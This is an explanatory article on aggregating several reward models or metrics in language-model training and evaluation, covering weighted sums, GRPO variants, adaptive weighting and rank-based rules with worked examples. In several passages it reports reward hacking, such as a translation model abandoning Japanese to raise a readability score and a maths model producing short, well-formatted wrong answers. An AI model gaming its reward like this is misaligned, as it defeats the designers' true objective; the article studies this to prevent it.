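# Combining several reward models or evaluation metrics without fixed weights

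## What does it mean to combine scores without fixed weights?

People who train or compare AI systems usually work with several scores at once, where a score is a number and higher means better. When a language model answers a maths problem, for example, one program can check the answer, another can count the words, and a second AI model can estimate how safe the text is. A candidate is whatever is being scored, either a single response to a prompt or a whole model on a leaderboard. A rule is a procedure that turns the candidates' scores into one reward, one choice or one ranking. The usual rule is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, which multiplies each score by a constant chosen in advance and adds the results. Other rules compute the constants from the scores themselves, use only which candidate beat which, or prevent a good result on one score from making up for a bad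 result on another.

### Where the scores come from

Some scores come from an evaluation metric, a fixed procedure such as running a program against its unit tests. Others come from a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people, or another AI system, would rate a response. OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of over-optimisation that only a careful human can judge how helpful or accurate a response is, and that predicting this judgement with a model is cheaper than asking a person.

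Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The model learns to give each response a number *r* so that the probability of response 2 beating response 1 is σ(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This is called the Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only the differences between rewards are meaningful. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. A reward of 3.0 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and one reward model's 3.0 need not mean the same as another's.

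A single reward model can also produce several scores. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes multi-attribute models, which learn one score per quality from graded ratings and then combine the scores in a weighted sum. Training pipelines combine scores from separate sources in a similar way. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 combined automatic checks with a learned reward model and added a length score with an explicit weight. Developers have to tune such weights by hand, and one component can dominate the training signal.

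### Equal weights depend on the units

Five invented candidates show the difficulty. The last two columns show the sum of the three scores with every weight set to 1, first using the original scores and then with correctness written as a fraction (0.90 instead of 90).

| Candidate | Correctness (0 to 100) | Safety (0 to 1) | Brevity (0 to 1) | Raw sum | Sum with correctness as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
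| A | 90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 91.52 | 2.42 |
| B | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 61.85 | 2.45 |
| C | 80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80.80 | 1.60 |
| D | 70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 70.90 | 1.60 |
| E | 55 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 56.73 | 2.28 |

A wins on the raw sum, and B comes fourth. If correctness is written as a fraction, B wins, although the candidates are the same. In the raw sum, one point of correctness counts as much as the whole range of the safety score, so safety and brevity can do little more than settle a near-tie. After the change of units, one point of correctness counts as much as 0.01 of safety. A weight of 100 on correctness would restore the old balance, but any weight above 1.1 puts A ahead of B, and few designers could justify choosing a weight that precisely.

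Economists who build composite indices of countries have the same problem. Munda and Nardo (2005) prove in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum fixes how much of one score makes up for losing one unit of the other. But the people who set the weights usually intend them to express how important each score is. Suppose an index lets 100 million euros of GDP make up for one percentage point fewer protected species. If the index measures GDP per head instead, the same trade-off might be 100 euros per head, and the ratio of the weights would have to fall from 100,000,000 to 100 even though nobody has changed their mind about how important conservation is.

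Munda and Nardo add that normalising the scores first does not remove the problem. Dividing each score by the highest in the set makes the exchange rate depend on that highest score, which nobody chose with trade-offs in mind. Their example, that dividing each country's figure by the leader's gives a different ratio for total GDP and for GDP per head, goes a little too far. GDP per head is a different variable, since it divides each country's total by a different population. Dividing by the highest score does cancel a pure change of unit, such as 90 to 0.90.

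The sum also loses information. C and D both total 1.60 in the last column, although C is more accurate and twice as safe, and D is three times as brief. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call this profile aliasing. Wang and colleagues give an example with two reward models, each scoring a different quality. A response that beats a reference response with probability 0.9 on both qualities gets the same summed reward as one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, even though the second response is more likely than not to lose on one quality.

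Using equal weights doesn't avoid the choice of weights either. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth treats the plain sum *x* + *y* as a substitute that people might use when the real value is α*x* + β*y* and they have no idea what α and β are.

### Choosing a candidate and training a policy

A rule for combining scores can be used to choose among finished candidates, as when a developer ranks models on a leaderboard, or samples *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-*n* sampling). The rule can also supply the reward for training, which changes the candidates themselves. The model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training shifts probability towards responses that receive higher rewards.

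Much recent work on combined rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round of it goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. In the original experiments the group had 64.
2. Each response gets a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the advantage, which expresses how much better than its group a response did:

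 *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

4. The update makes every word-piece of a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every word-piece of a response with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the advantage scales the push. A cap on the change per update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model hold the policy back.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about the size of the policy to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second network. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when there are several scores, developers usually add them first and then apply the formula to the total.

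The dependence on units then enters the training signal. Treat A to E as five responses to one prompt, and the two sums give these advantages:

| Response | Advantage, correctness out of 100 | Advantage, correctness as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.52 | +0.90 |
| B | −0.83 | +0.98 |
| C | +0.67 | −1.21 |
| D | −0.12 | −1.21 |
| E | −1.24 | +0.54 |

Three of the five change sign. Training makes C more likely and B less likely when correctness is scored out of 100, and does the reverse when it is scored as a fraction. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't prevent this, because the division comes after the scores are added, when correctness already dominates the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that rescaling individual scores can change how GRPO ranks responses.

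Some developers leave out the division for a different reason. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division inflates the advantages on prompts where rewards hardly vary. Without it, the advantages above would change in size but not in sign.

### The true objective and reward hacking

The true objective is what the designers want, and scores only approximate it. Neth's everyday examples are test scores, which approximate education, and step counts, which approximate health. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse on the true objective.

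Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of a translation-accuracy score and a readability score. Avoiding difficult Japanese words raised the readability score, and the model eventually stopped writing Japanese characters. One English output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. An AI judge that played no part in the training preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

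*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea. *J*(π) is the average measured reward of a policy π, and *J*\*(π) is its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ for which *J*(π) < *J*(π′) but *J*\*(π) > *J*\*(π′). In the paper's example, an owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. The measured reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the second. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

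Skalse and colleagues show that, once every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two order all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any usable score is therefore hackable in this sense, so the term describes what could happen more than what has happened. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for a particular training run, as occurring when the optimised policy has lower true reward than a chosen base policy. If true reward rises a lot during a run and then falls a little, the run shows that the pair is hackable under the first definition, but it does not count as reward hacking under the second.

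The amount of optimisation matters as much as the objective. OpenAI measures this amount by how far the distribution of responses has moved from its starting point, in units called nats. In its summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-*n* sampling would need an *n* of around 60,000 to move the distribution that far. A rule that picks well among eight responses may therefore fail as a training reward.

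This can happen even when the scores are not faulty. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because short, well-formatted wrong answers were easier to produce. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of GRPO that the rule alone can cause such a drift.

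### Several estimates of one quality

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained to predict the same thing, such as helpfulness. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) builds one by copying a pre-trained model several times, giving each copy a new random final layer, and training each on its own random selection of the comparisons. Because the members all predict the same quality, disagreement between them is a sign of error. Averaging their scores reduces the noise. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) also tries a more cautious formula, the mean minus β times the standard deviation, which lowers a response's score when the members disagree about it.

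That formula makes little sense for scores that measure different qualities. With correctness as a fraction and β = 1, it gives C 0.28 and D 0.36. D ranks higher because its three scores are closer together, even though it is the least safe candidate in the table. C's scores are spread out because it is accurate but long-winded, which is no reason to doubt them.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that taking the minimum or median score from an ensemble of reward models is meaningless if each model has its own zero point for a prompt. It fixes this by adding a training term that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. A weighted sum can rank responses to one prompt without this fix, because shifting a model's zero point changes every response's total by the same amount. *Helping or Herding?* also finds that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.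 Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that the members share, and no way of combining the members' scores can reveal an error that all of them make.

### Three meanings of "no fixed weights"

The smallest change to the weighted sum is to keep adding the scores but calculate the weights from data. Ichihara and colleagues divide each score by its standard deviation within the group. Yuan and colleagues raise a score's weight during training when it lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. Both methods still trade one score against another at some rate, even though nobody specified it, so a high brevity score can still make up for a wrong answer.

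A rule can instead use only the order of the scores. On correctness the order is A, C, D, B, E whether the scale ends at 1 or at 100, so the units don't matter. But A's lead of 10 points over C then counts for no more than B's lead of 5 over E. Order-based rules also don't quite fit the usual formal definition. Li and colleagues define an aggregation rule as a function of one candidate's own scores, but a candidate's rank also depends on the other candidates' scores, and adding a candidate can change which of two existing ones ranks higher overall.

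In the strongest sense, combining scores without fixed weights means that a high score on one metric can never make up for a low score on another. Munda and Nardo call rules that allow this compensatory, and they conclude that anyone who intends weights to express importance must use a non-compensatory rule. Under such a rule, D's safety score of 0.30 remains a defect however brief D is. However, non-compensatory rules may leave many pairs of candidates undecided, or may require someone to choose which score takes priority.

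Common lists of methods mix these meanings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, lists normalised sums alongside lexicographic order, Pareto fronts and constraints, under which one maximises a main score while keeping the others within limits. A method that doesn't trade one score against another can still depend on the units. If each candidate is judged by its lowest score, B wins on the raw table and A wins once correctness is expressed as a fraction, the opposite of what happened with the sum.

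| Family | How the rule works | Do units matter? | Can one score offset another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised weights | Divide each score by its own spread, then add | No | Yes |
| Adaptive weights | Raise the weight of lagging scores during training | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks | Give a point for every rival beaten on each score, then add (Borda count) | No | Yes |
| Percentile thresholds | Replace a score by the share of a reference policy's responses that score no higher, and set a bar on that share | No | Depends on how one joins the results |
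| Pareto comparison | Prefer a candidate that is at least as good on every score and better on one | No | No |
| Priority orders | Use the next score only to break ties (lexicographic order), or withhold credit for one score until another is satisfied (a gate) | Only for gates that add up credit | Not against a score with higher priority |
| Worst case | Judge each candidate by its lowest score | Yes | No |

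## Can normalised or adaptive weights stop one score from dominating?

Normalising the scores before adding them stops a score from dominating because of its units or spread. A score can also dominate because it is easy to earn, and adaptive weights are meant to correct for that. Both methods use a formula to set the weights, so the weights depend on which formula is used.

### Standardise first, then add

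Instead of adding the scores and applying GRPO's formula to the total, Ichihara and colleagues standardise each score first, in a method called MO-GRPO. Liu and colleagues did the same four months later in GDPO. For each prompt, both methods go through these steps:

1. Take one score, and calculate its mean and standard deviation over the group of responses.
2. Subtract that mean from each response's score and divide by that standard deviation.
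3. Do the same for every other score.
4. Add up each response's standardised scores:

 *A*ᵢ = Σₖ (*r*ₖ,ᵢ − meanₖ) / stdₖ

GDPO then standardises the results again across the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of scores. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

The five invented responses from the first table come out like this:

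| Response | Correctness | Safety | Brevity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.48 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +2.17 |
| B | −0.86 | +0.88 | +1.12 | +1.14 |
| C | +0.70 | −0.44 | −1.77 | −1.51 |
| D | −0.08 | −1.77 | −0.23 | −2.07 |
| E | −1.25 | +0.79 | +0.73 | +0.28 |

A wins whether the correctness scale runs to 1 or to 100. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, never changes the ranking. C and D, which tied at 1.60 in the plain sum, no longer tie.

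Liu and colleagues illustrate a second benefit with two responses and two pass/fail rewards. In one group the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group the second response earns both rewards, and the totals are (0, 2). If GRPO adds first, both groups get the advantages (−0.71, 0.71), because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. If each reward is standardised first, the (0, 1) group keeps those values and the (0, 2) group gets (−1.41, 1.41), since each of the two rewards contributes 0.71. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by *n* − 1. Dividing by *n*, as in the table, gives 1 and 2 in place of 0.71 and 1.41.)

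Liu and colleagues overstate what GDPO does in their three-response example, though. If responses 1 and 2 earn only the first reward and response 3 earns only the second, every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. Standardising each reward separately does produce non-zero values, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them. GDPO's standardising reduces the number of different reward profiles that receive the same advantages, but some still do.

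### How much GDPO improves on GRPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. For tool calling, in which a model chooses a program and fills in its parameters, they trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples and averaged the results of five runs. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. For mathematics, they used 40,000 competition problems and rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word-pieces). For coding, they used 24,000 problems, with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that a program could earn only by passing every test. A second coding set-up added a reward for running without errors.

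| Test and model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Second measure, GRPO → GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% | Correct format: 76.3% → 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% | Correct format: 81.6% → 82.2% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | Too long: 10.8% → 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | Too long: 2.1% → 0.2% |
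| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | Too long: 2.5% → 0.1% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B, two rewards | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% | Too long: 14.2% → 14.3% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B, three rewards | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% | Programs with errors: 3.9% → 2.5% |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and tied in one. It produced fewer over-long responses in all 15. On AIME, a hard competition for American school students, every model did worse after training than before, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost in training for shorter responses but did not eliminate it.

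Leaving out GRPO's division altogether also keeps (0, 1) and (0, 2) apart, but the 1.5B tool-calling model trained that way scored 0% on format. Liu and colleagues attribute GDPO's gains to finer distinctions between responses. In tool calling, however, GDPO also changes the balance between the rewards, because correctness spans six points and format only one, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

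In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, the model trained with GRPO stopped writing Japanese, while MO-GRPO kept both scores slightly above their starting values. The AI judge preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the original Llama model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO model's.

### The weight hidden in the standard deviation

Dividing a score by its standard deviation is the same as weighting it by one over that deviation. With correctness as a fraction, the standard deviations in the table are 0.128 for correctness, 0.227 for safety and 0.260 for brevity. The implied weights are 7.81, 4.41 and 3.85, so a unit of correctness counts 1.77 times as much as a unit of safety. When the other two scores had equal weights, a correctness weight more than 1.1 times theirs was enough to put A ahead of B. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how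 much the scores happened to vary across five responses.

The ranking of A and B depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose the policy writes a sixth response, F, which is completely wrong (correctness 0) and average on the other two scores. Correctness now varies much more, so its weight falls by more than half. B then beats A by 2.22 to 1.81, although neither response has changed.

Standardising also keeps a score influential when almost all responses already do well on it. If 7 of 8 responses pass a format check, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failing response gets −2.65 and each passing response gets 0.38. If 4 of 8 had passed, the values would be −1 and +1. The eight squared values add up to 8 in both cases, so by this measure the format check keeps the same influence until all eight responses pass, when its contribution drops to zero.

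Small remaining differences may also be noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses, where one objective is nearly solved and its scores vary only by ±0.05. Standardising turns that variation into ±1.41, while the one response that really stands out on the other objective gets +1.73 for it. The noise is then enough to push that response out of first place.

### Unequal influence can be useful

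MO-GRPO aims to give every score the same influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that is a good aim for rubric scores. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, such as "names a source". The score for each criterion is an AI judge's log-probability of "yes", meaning the response meets it, minus its log-probability of "no". A criterion's gain is the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. For the judge Mistral-7B, the average gain was 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3 across criteria.

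With equal weights on *K* criteria, meeting criterion *k* adds gainₖ/*K* to the reward instead of 1/*K*. If the gain is 30 on one criterion and 10 on each of two others, a response that meets only the first ranks above one that meets both of the others, because its gains total 30 rather than 20.

Rescaling the criteria to a common scale made rankings less accurate in Fan and colleagues' tests. They used the true labels, which nobody would have in practice, to rescale each criterion so that responses that fail it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1. The share of candidate groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another.

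To explain the drop, they split the difference in reward between response *i*, which meets more criteria, and response *j* into three parts:

*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ = *B* + *G* + *E*

*B* is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. *G* comes from the unequal gains, and *E* is the judge's remaining error. *G* is positive when *i* has the advantage on high-gain criteria and negative when *j* does. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when *G* was positive and 86.44% when it was negative. Equalising the gains removes *G* both where it helps the ranking and where it harms it. Equalising also requires dividing by small gains, which magnifies the judge's error on the criteria where the judge separates good from bad responses least.

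Fan and colleagues propose clipping instead. Their method estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group and clips scores to that range, so that no single criterion can decide the ranking with an extreme value. It ranked candidates best among the methods they compared. Their result doesn't apply directly to GDPO, because standardising divides by the total spread and not by the gain. But it shows that equal influence can make a ranking worse even when every criterion matters equally.

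### Scores that rise and fall together

Ichihara and colleagues measure a score's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Suppose two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Under GRPO, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Under MO-GRPO, both are 0.71. With *K* unrelated scores, MO-GRPO gives each a correlation of 1/√*K*.

Their formula gives a less even result when scores are related. If two of three scores always agree, each of those two has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third has a correlation of 0.45. Adding a second readability metric to a pipeline therefore roughly doubles the weight on readability, and standardising doesn't correct for this.

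Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, look at what correlation does to the size of the update. The variance of a total is the sum of the scores' variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. When scores rise and fall together the total varies more, GRPO divides by a larger number, and the update shrinks. When scores conflict, the update grows. Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful, but large-scale scores control it. In their example with three rewards, two have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, yet the third has such a wide range that its variance makes up 91% of the total. CorrGRPO therefore replaces the covariances with correlations *ρ*, which have no units:

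*A*ᵢ = Σₖ (*r*ₖ,ᵢ − meanₖ) / √(Σₖ Σₘ *ρ*ₖₘ)

For *K* unrelated scores the divisor is √*K*, and for *K* identical ones it is *K*.

The experiments covered coding models of four sizes, trained with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, the largest model solved 51.5% of problems with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. At the 1.5B size, CorrGRPO's gain over GRPO was only 0.8 points. On tool calling, where GDPO was not tested, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points with both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

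The numerator is still the plain sum, so CorrGRPO doesn't change the balance between scores. Hu and colleagues set that balance by hand, with a weight of 0.60 on passing all tests and 0.05 on format. For response B in the invented table, the formula gives an advantage of −6.61 when correctness is scored out of 100 and +0.24 when it is scored out of 1. The size of the update also depends on the units, which it doesn't in GRPO.

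### Weights that move during training

Lowering a score's weight may have little effect if that score is much easier to raise than the others. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of over-long AIME responses changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. It rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

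A nearly solved score can outweigh the others. Take the eight responses again, 7 of which pass the format check, and suppose that 2 are correct. Standardising gives a correct answer +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If one of the correct answers is the response with the bad format, its format score of −2.65 brings its total to 1.73 − 2.65 = −0.91. A wrong answer in the right format gets −0.20. GDPO would make that correct answer less likely, and would penalise it more than the wrong ones.

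Three methods from 2026 shift weight away from such a score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the most direct formula. They standardise each score as GDPO does and then multiply it by

*w*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)^γ

where *w*ₖ is a weight set in advance and *s*ₖ is the saturation, meaning how far the batch average has climbed from the score's lowest possible value to its highest. The exponent γ controls how strongly the method discounts a score that is close to its maximum. In the example, saturation is 0.875 for format and 0.25 for correctness. With γ = 0.75, the weights are 0.21 and 0.81, and the correct answer with the bad format now gets +0.84. The sign changes at γ = 0.24, according to a threshold that Wang and colleagues derive.

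He and colleagues use spread instead of distance from the maximum. Their method, SAW, gives each score a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

*w*ₖ = CVₖ / Σₘ CVₘ, with CVₖ = stdₖ / meanₖ

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) is named for the way scores improve at different stages of training. In the tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward started to climb quickly only after that. SAW then moved weight to format, which levelled off sooner than it did under GRPO. In the example of eight responses, correctness gets 82% of the weight and format 18%.

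Yuan and colleagues combine three signals in Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). For each score, AMRP tracks a running mean μₖ, a standard deviation σₖ and the latest change in the mean, Δₖ. It then calculates

- shortfall: *S*ₖ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μₖ)), which is large when the score lags behind the average μ̄ of all the means;
- volatility: *V*ₖ = 1 + σₖ/μₖ, which is large when results vary widely;
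- recent progress: *P*ₖ = softplus(−5Δₖ), which is large when the score has stalled or is falling.

Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive. Each weight is the product *S*ₖ*V*ₖ*P*ₖ, rescaled so that the weights average 1. If neither score in the example is changing, correctness gets a weight of 1.90 and format 0.10. A wrong answer in the right format then earns 0.10 and a correct answer in the wrong format earns 1.90, whereas both would earn 1 under equal weights.

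The gains over fixed weights range from very large to barely visible:

| Method and test | Fixed weights | Moving weights |
|---|---|---|
| AMRP with GRPO: mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| AMRP with GDPO: the same | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| AMRP with GRPO: answers with citations, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 75.6 |
| AMRP with GRPO: open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| SAW with GRPO: tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6% | 33.5% |
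| SAW with GDPO: tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| SAW with GRPO: summaries, points out of 20 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Saturation-aware, compared with GDPO: mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 42.6% | 49.9% |

The largest gain is measured against a very poor baseline. Training with equal weights had lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 18 points from the untrained model's 55.9%, and GDPO's standardising alone recovers most of that loss. AMRP's gain is small on open-ended requests, where the scores mostly improve together and there is little imbalance to correct. Yuan and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from adapting the weights and not simply from favouring accuracy. Their claim is supported by the result for a fixed 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 split in favour of accuracy, which reached only 45.9%. But AMRP can produce far more uneven weights than this 2 to 1 ratio, so a more uneven fixed split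 would be a fairer comparison.

Wang and colleagues ran several of these methods in the same codebase. Saturation-aware reweighting reached 49.9% and SAW 47.4%, both with about 855 tokens per response. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 2 points over two or three runs each. The untrained model scored 47.8% but used 2,212 tokens per response.

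SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, while a rival method that derives weights from each score's gradient added between 159% and 189%. However, He and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards. Also, adding a constant to a score changes its coefficient of variation, and therefore its weight.

Spread and distance from the maximum can both be misleading signs of whether a score can still improve. If every response gets the same mediocre score, the spread is small and SAW treats the score as learned. If no response can reach a score's maximum, saturation-aware reweighting keeps giving that score weight even when it can't improve further.

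### Does anyone escape choosing weights?

Ichihara and colleagues present MO-GRPO as removing the need to tune reward scales by hand. That is correct for differences in units, but the method does not determine how important each score should be. The next table shows the weights each formula implies for the five invented responses, treating them as a whole batch in which no average is changing. Correctness is measured as a fraction, and the weight on safety is fixed at 1 for comparison.

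| Formula | Correctness | Safety | Brevity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, with or without CorrGRPO | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | B |
| Standardised (MO-GRPO, GDPO) | 1.77 | 1 | 0.87 | A |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.96 | A |
| AMRP | 0.86 | 1 | 1.21 | B |
| SAW on raw scores | 0.56 | 1 | 1.21 | B |
| SAW on standardised scores | 0.99 | 1 | 1.06 | B |

None of these formulas accounts for how much accuracy matters to the user, and the choice between A and B depends on which formula the developer picks. SAW on raw scores still depends on the units. Its weights stay the same when correctness is scored out of 100 instead of 1, but the correctness scores become 100 times larger, so A wins.

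The settings inside the formulas also act as weights. When Wang and colleagues raised γ from 0.25 to 1, the average correctness reward rose from 0.476 to 0.540 and the length reward fell from 0.986 to 0.899. They chose 0.75 as a compromise, much as one might choose a weight on length. SAW and AMRP also let developers multiply in their own priorities.

Deciding whether an adaptive method did better also requires weighting the scores. AMRP raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 23 points over fixed weights, but format compliance fell from 94.4% to 70.2% and the length score from 94.2% to 69.3%. If the three scores count equally, as they did in the fixed-weight reward, their average fell from 75.4 to 66.8. AMRP is better here only for someone who thinks accuracy matters more than format and length, and that person could have expressed this preference by giving accuracy a larger weight.

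Adaptive weighting also can't distinguish a neglected score from a broken one. Wang and colleagues set the length reward to zero for about 30% of responses, whatever their length, which made the score look further from its maximum than it was. Compared with clean runs, correctness was 5.9 points lower under GDPO, 2.3 lower under SAW and 2.1 lower under saturation-aware reweighting. Training had raised correctness by about 10 to 12 points in the clean runs. These are single runs, and at 10% corruption no method lost more than 0.4 points. MO-GRPO can also collapse when an auxiliary reward is easy to earn.

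## What changes when ranks replace scores?

Normalised and adaptive weights both depend on the size of the scores. Rank rules use only the order of candidates on each score, and there are several ways to merge those orders.

### Four rules based on order

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each score, and then adds the points. Among five candidates, first place on a score is worth 4 points and last place 0. The five invented candidates get these results:

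| Candidate | Correctness | Safety | Brevity | Borda count | Mean win rate | Rivals beaten on most scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0.75 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 3 |

A candidate's mean win rate is the share of rivals it beats on each score, averaged over all the scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes how HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, used this rate to rank language models across 16 core scenarios. Another HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports mean scores instead.

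If every candidate has every score, the mean win rate is the Borda count divided by a constant (here 3 scores × 4 rivals = 12), so both give the same order. The orders can differ when scores are missing. Suppose nobody measured E's correctness, on which it came last. Its mean win rate, now averaged over only safety and brevity, rises to 0.75, and E moves ahead of A and B, both at 0.67. By Borda count, E is third with 6 points, behind B with 8 and A with 7, because it gets no points for the missing score.

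*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) handles missing scores by averaging over every complete ranking that fits the known results. E could take any of five places on correctness, so it gets 2 points on average, and the totals become B 8.2, E 8.0 and A 7.8. E still gains from the missing score, because it actually came last on correctness and is now given an average place.

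Pairwise majority compares candidates two at a time, and the one ahead on more scores wins. This gives the order B, E, A, C, D. Voting theorists call a candidate like B, which beats every rival, a Condorcet winner. There isn't always one, since one candidate can beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. The Copeland rule ranks candidates by their majority wins minus their majority losses, so it produces a ranking even when there is no Condorcet winner.

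Pairwise majority ranks E above A because E beats A on two of the three scores, safety and brevity. The Borda count reverses this order because E is only one place ahead on each of those scores, while A is four places ahead on correctness. The Borda count therefore roughly reflects the distance between two candidates on each score, measured by how many others rank between them.

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking that disagrees as little as possible with the separate orders. With three scores and ten pairs of candidates, there are 30 comparisons. The order B, E, A, C, D contradicts 7 of them, which is the minimum, and the Borda order contradicts 8. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, and the number grows so fast with more candidates that an exact search is often impractical. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the Kemeny consensus as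 the ideal but uses the Borda count, which has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements.

### What ranks remove and what they discard

Ranks cancel any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, whereas standardising cancels only changes of scale and zero point. Suppose a metric expresses correctness as a fraction but reports its square. On the plain sum, B had led A by 2.45 to 2.42, but A now leads by 2.33 to 2.21, while the Borda count stays at 9 to 8.

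Extreme values also lose their influence. Under standardised weights, adding response F, which has a correctness of 0 and average scores otherwise, put B ahead of A. With F in the group, the Borda count is 12 for B and 11 for A, so the gap between them stays at one point. Adding a different response could still produce a tie if it ranked between them on correctness but on no other metric, and two such responses would put A ahead.

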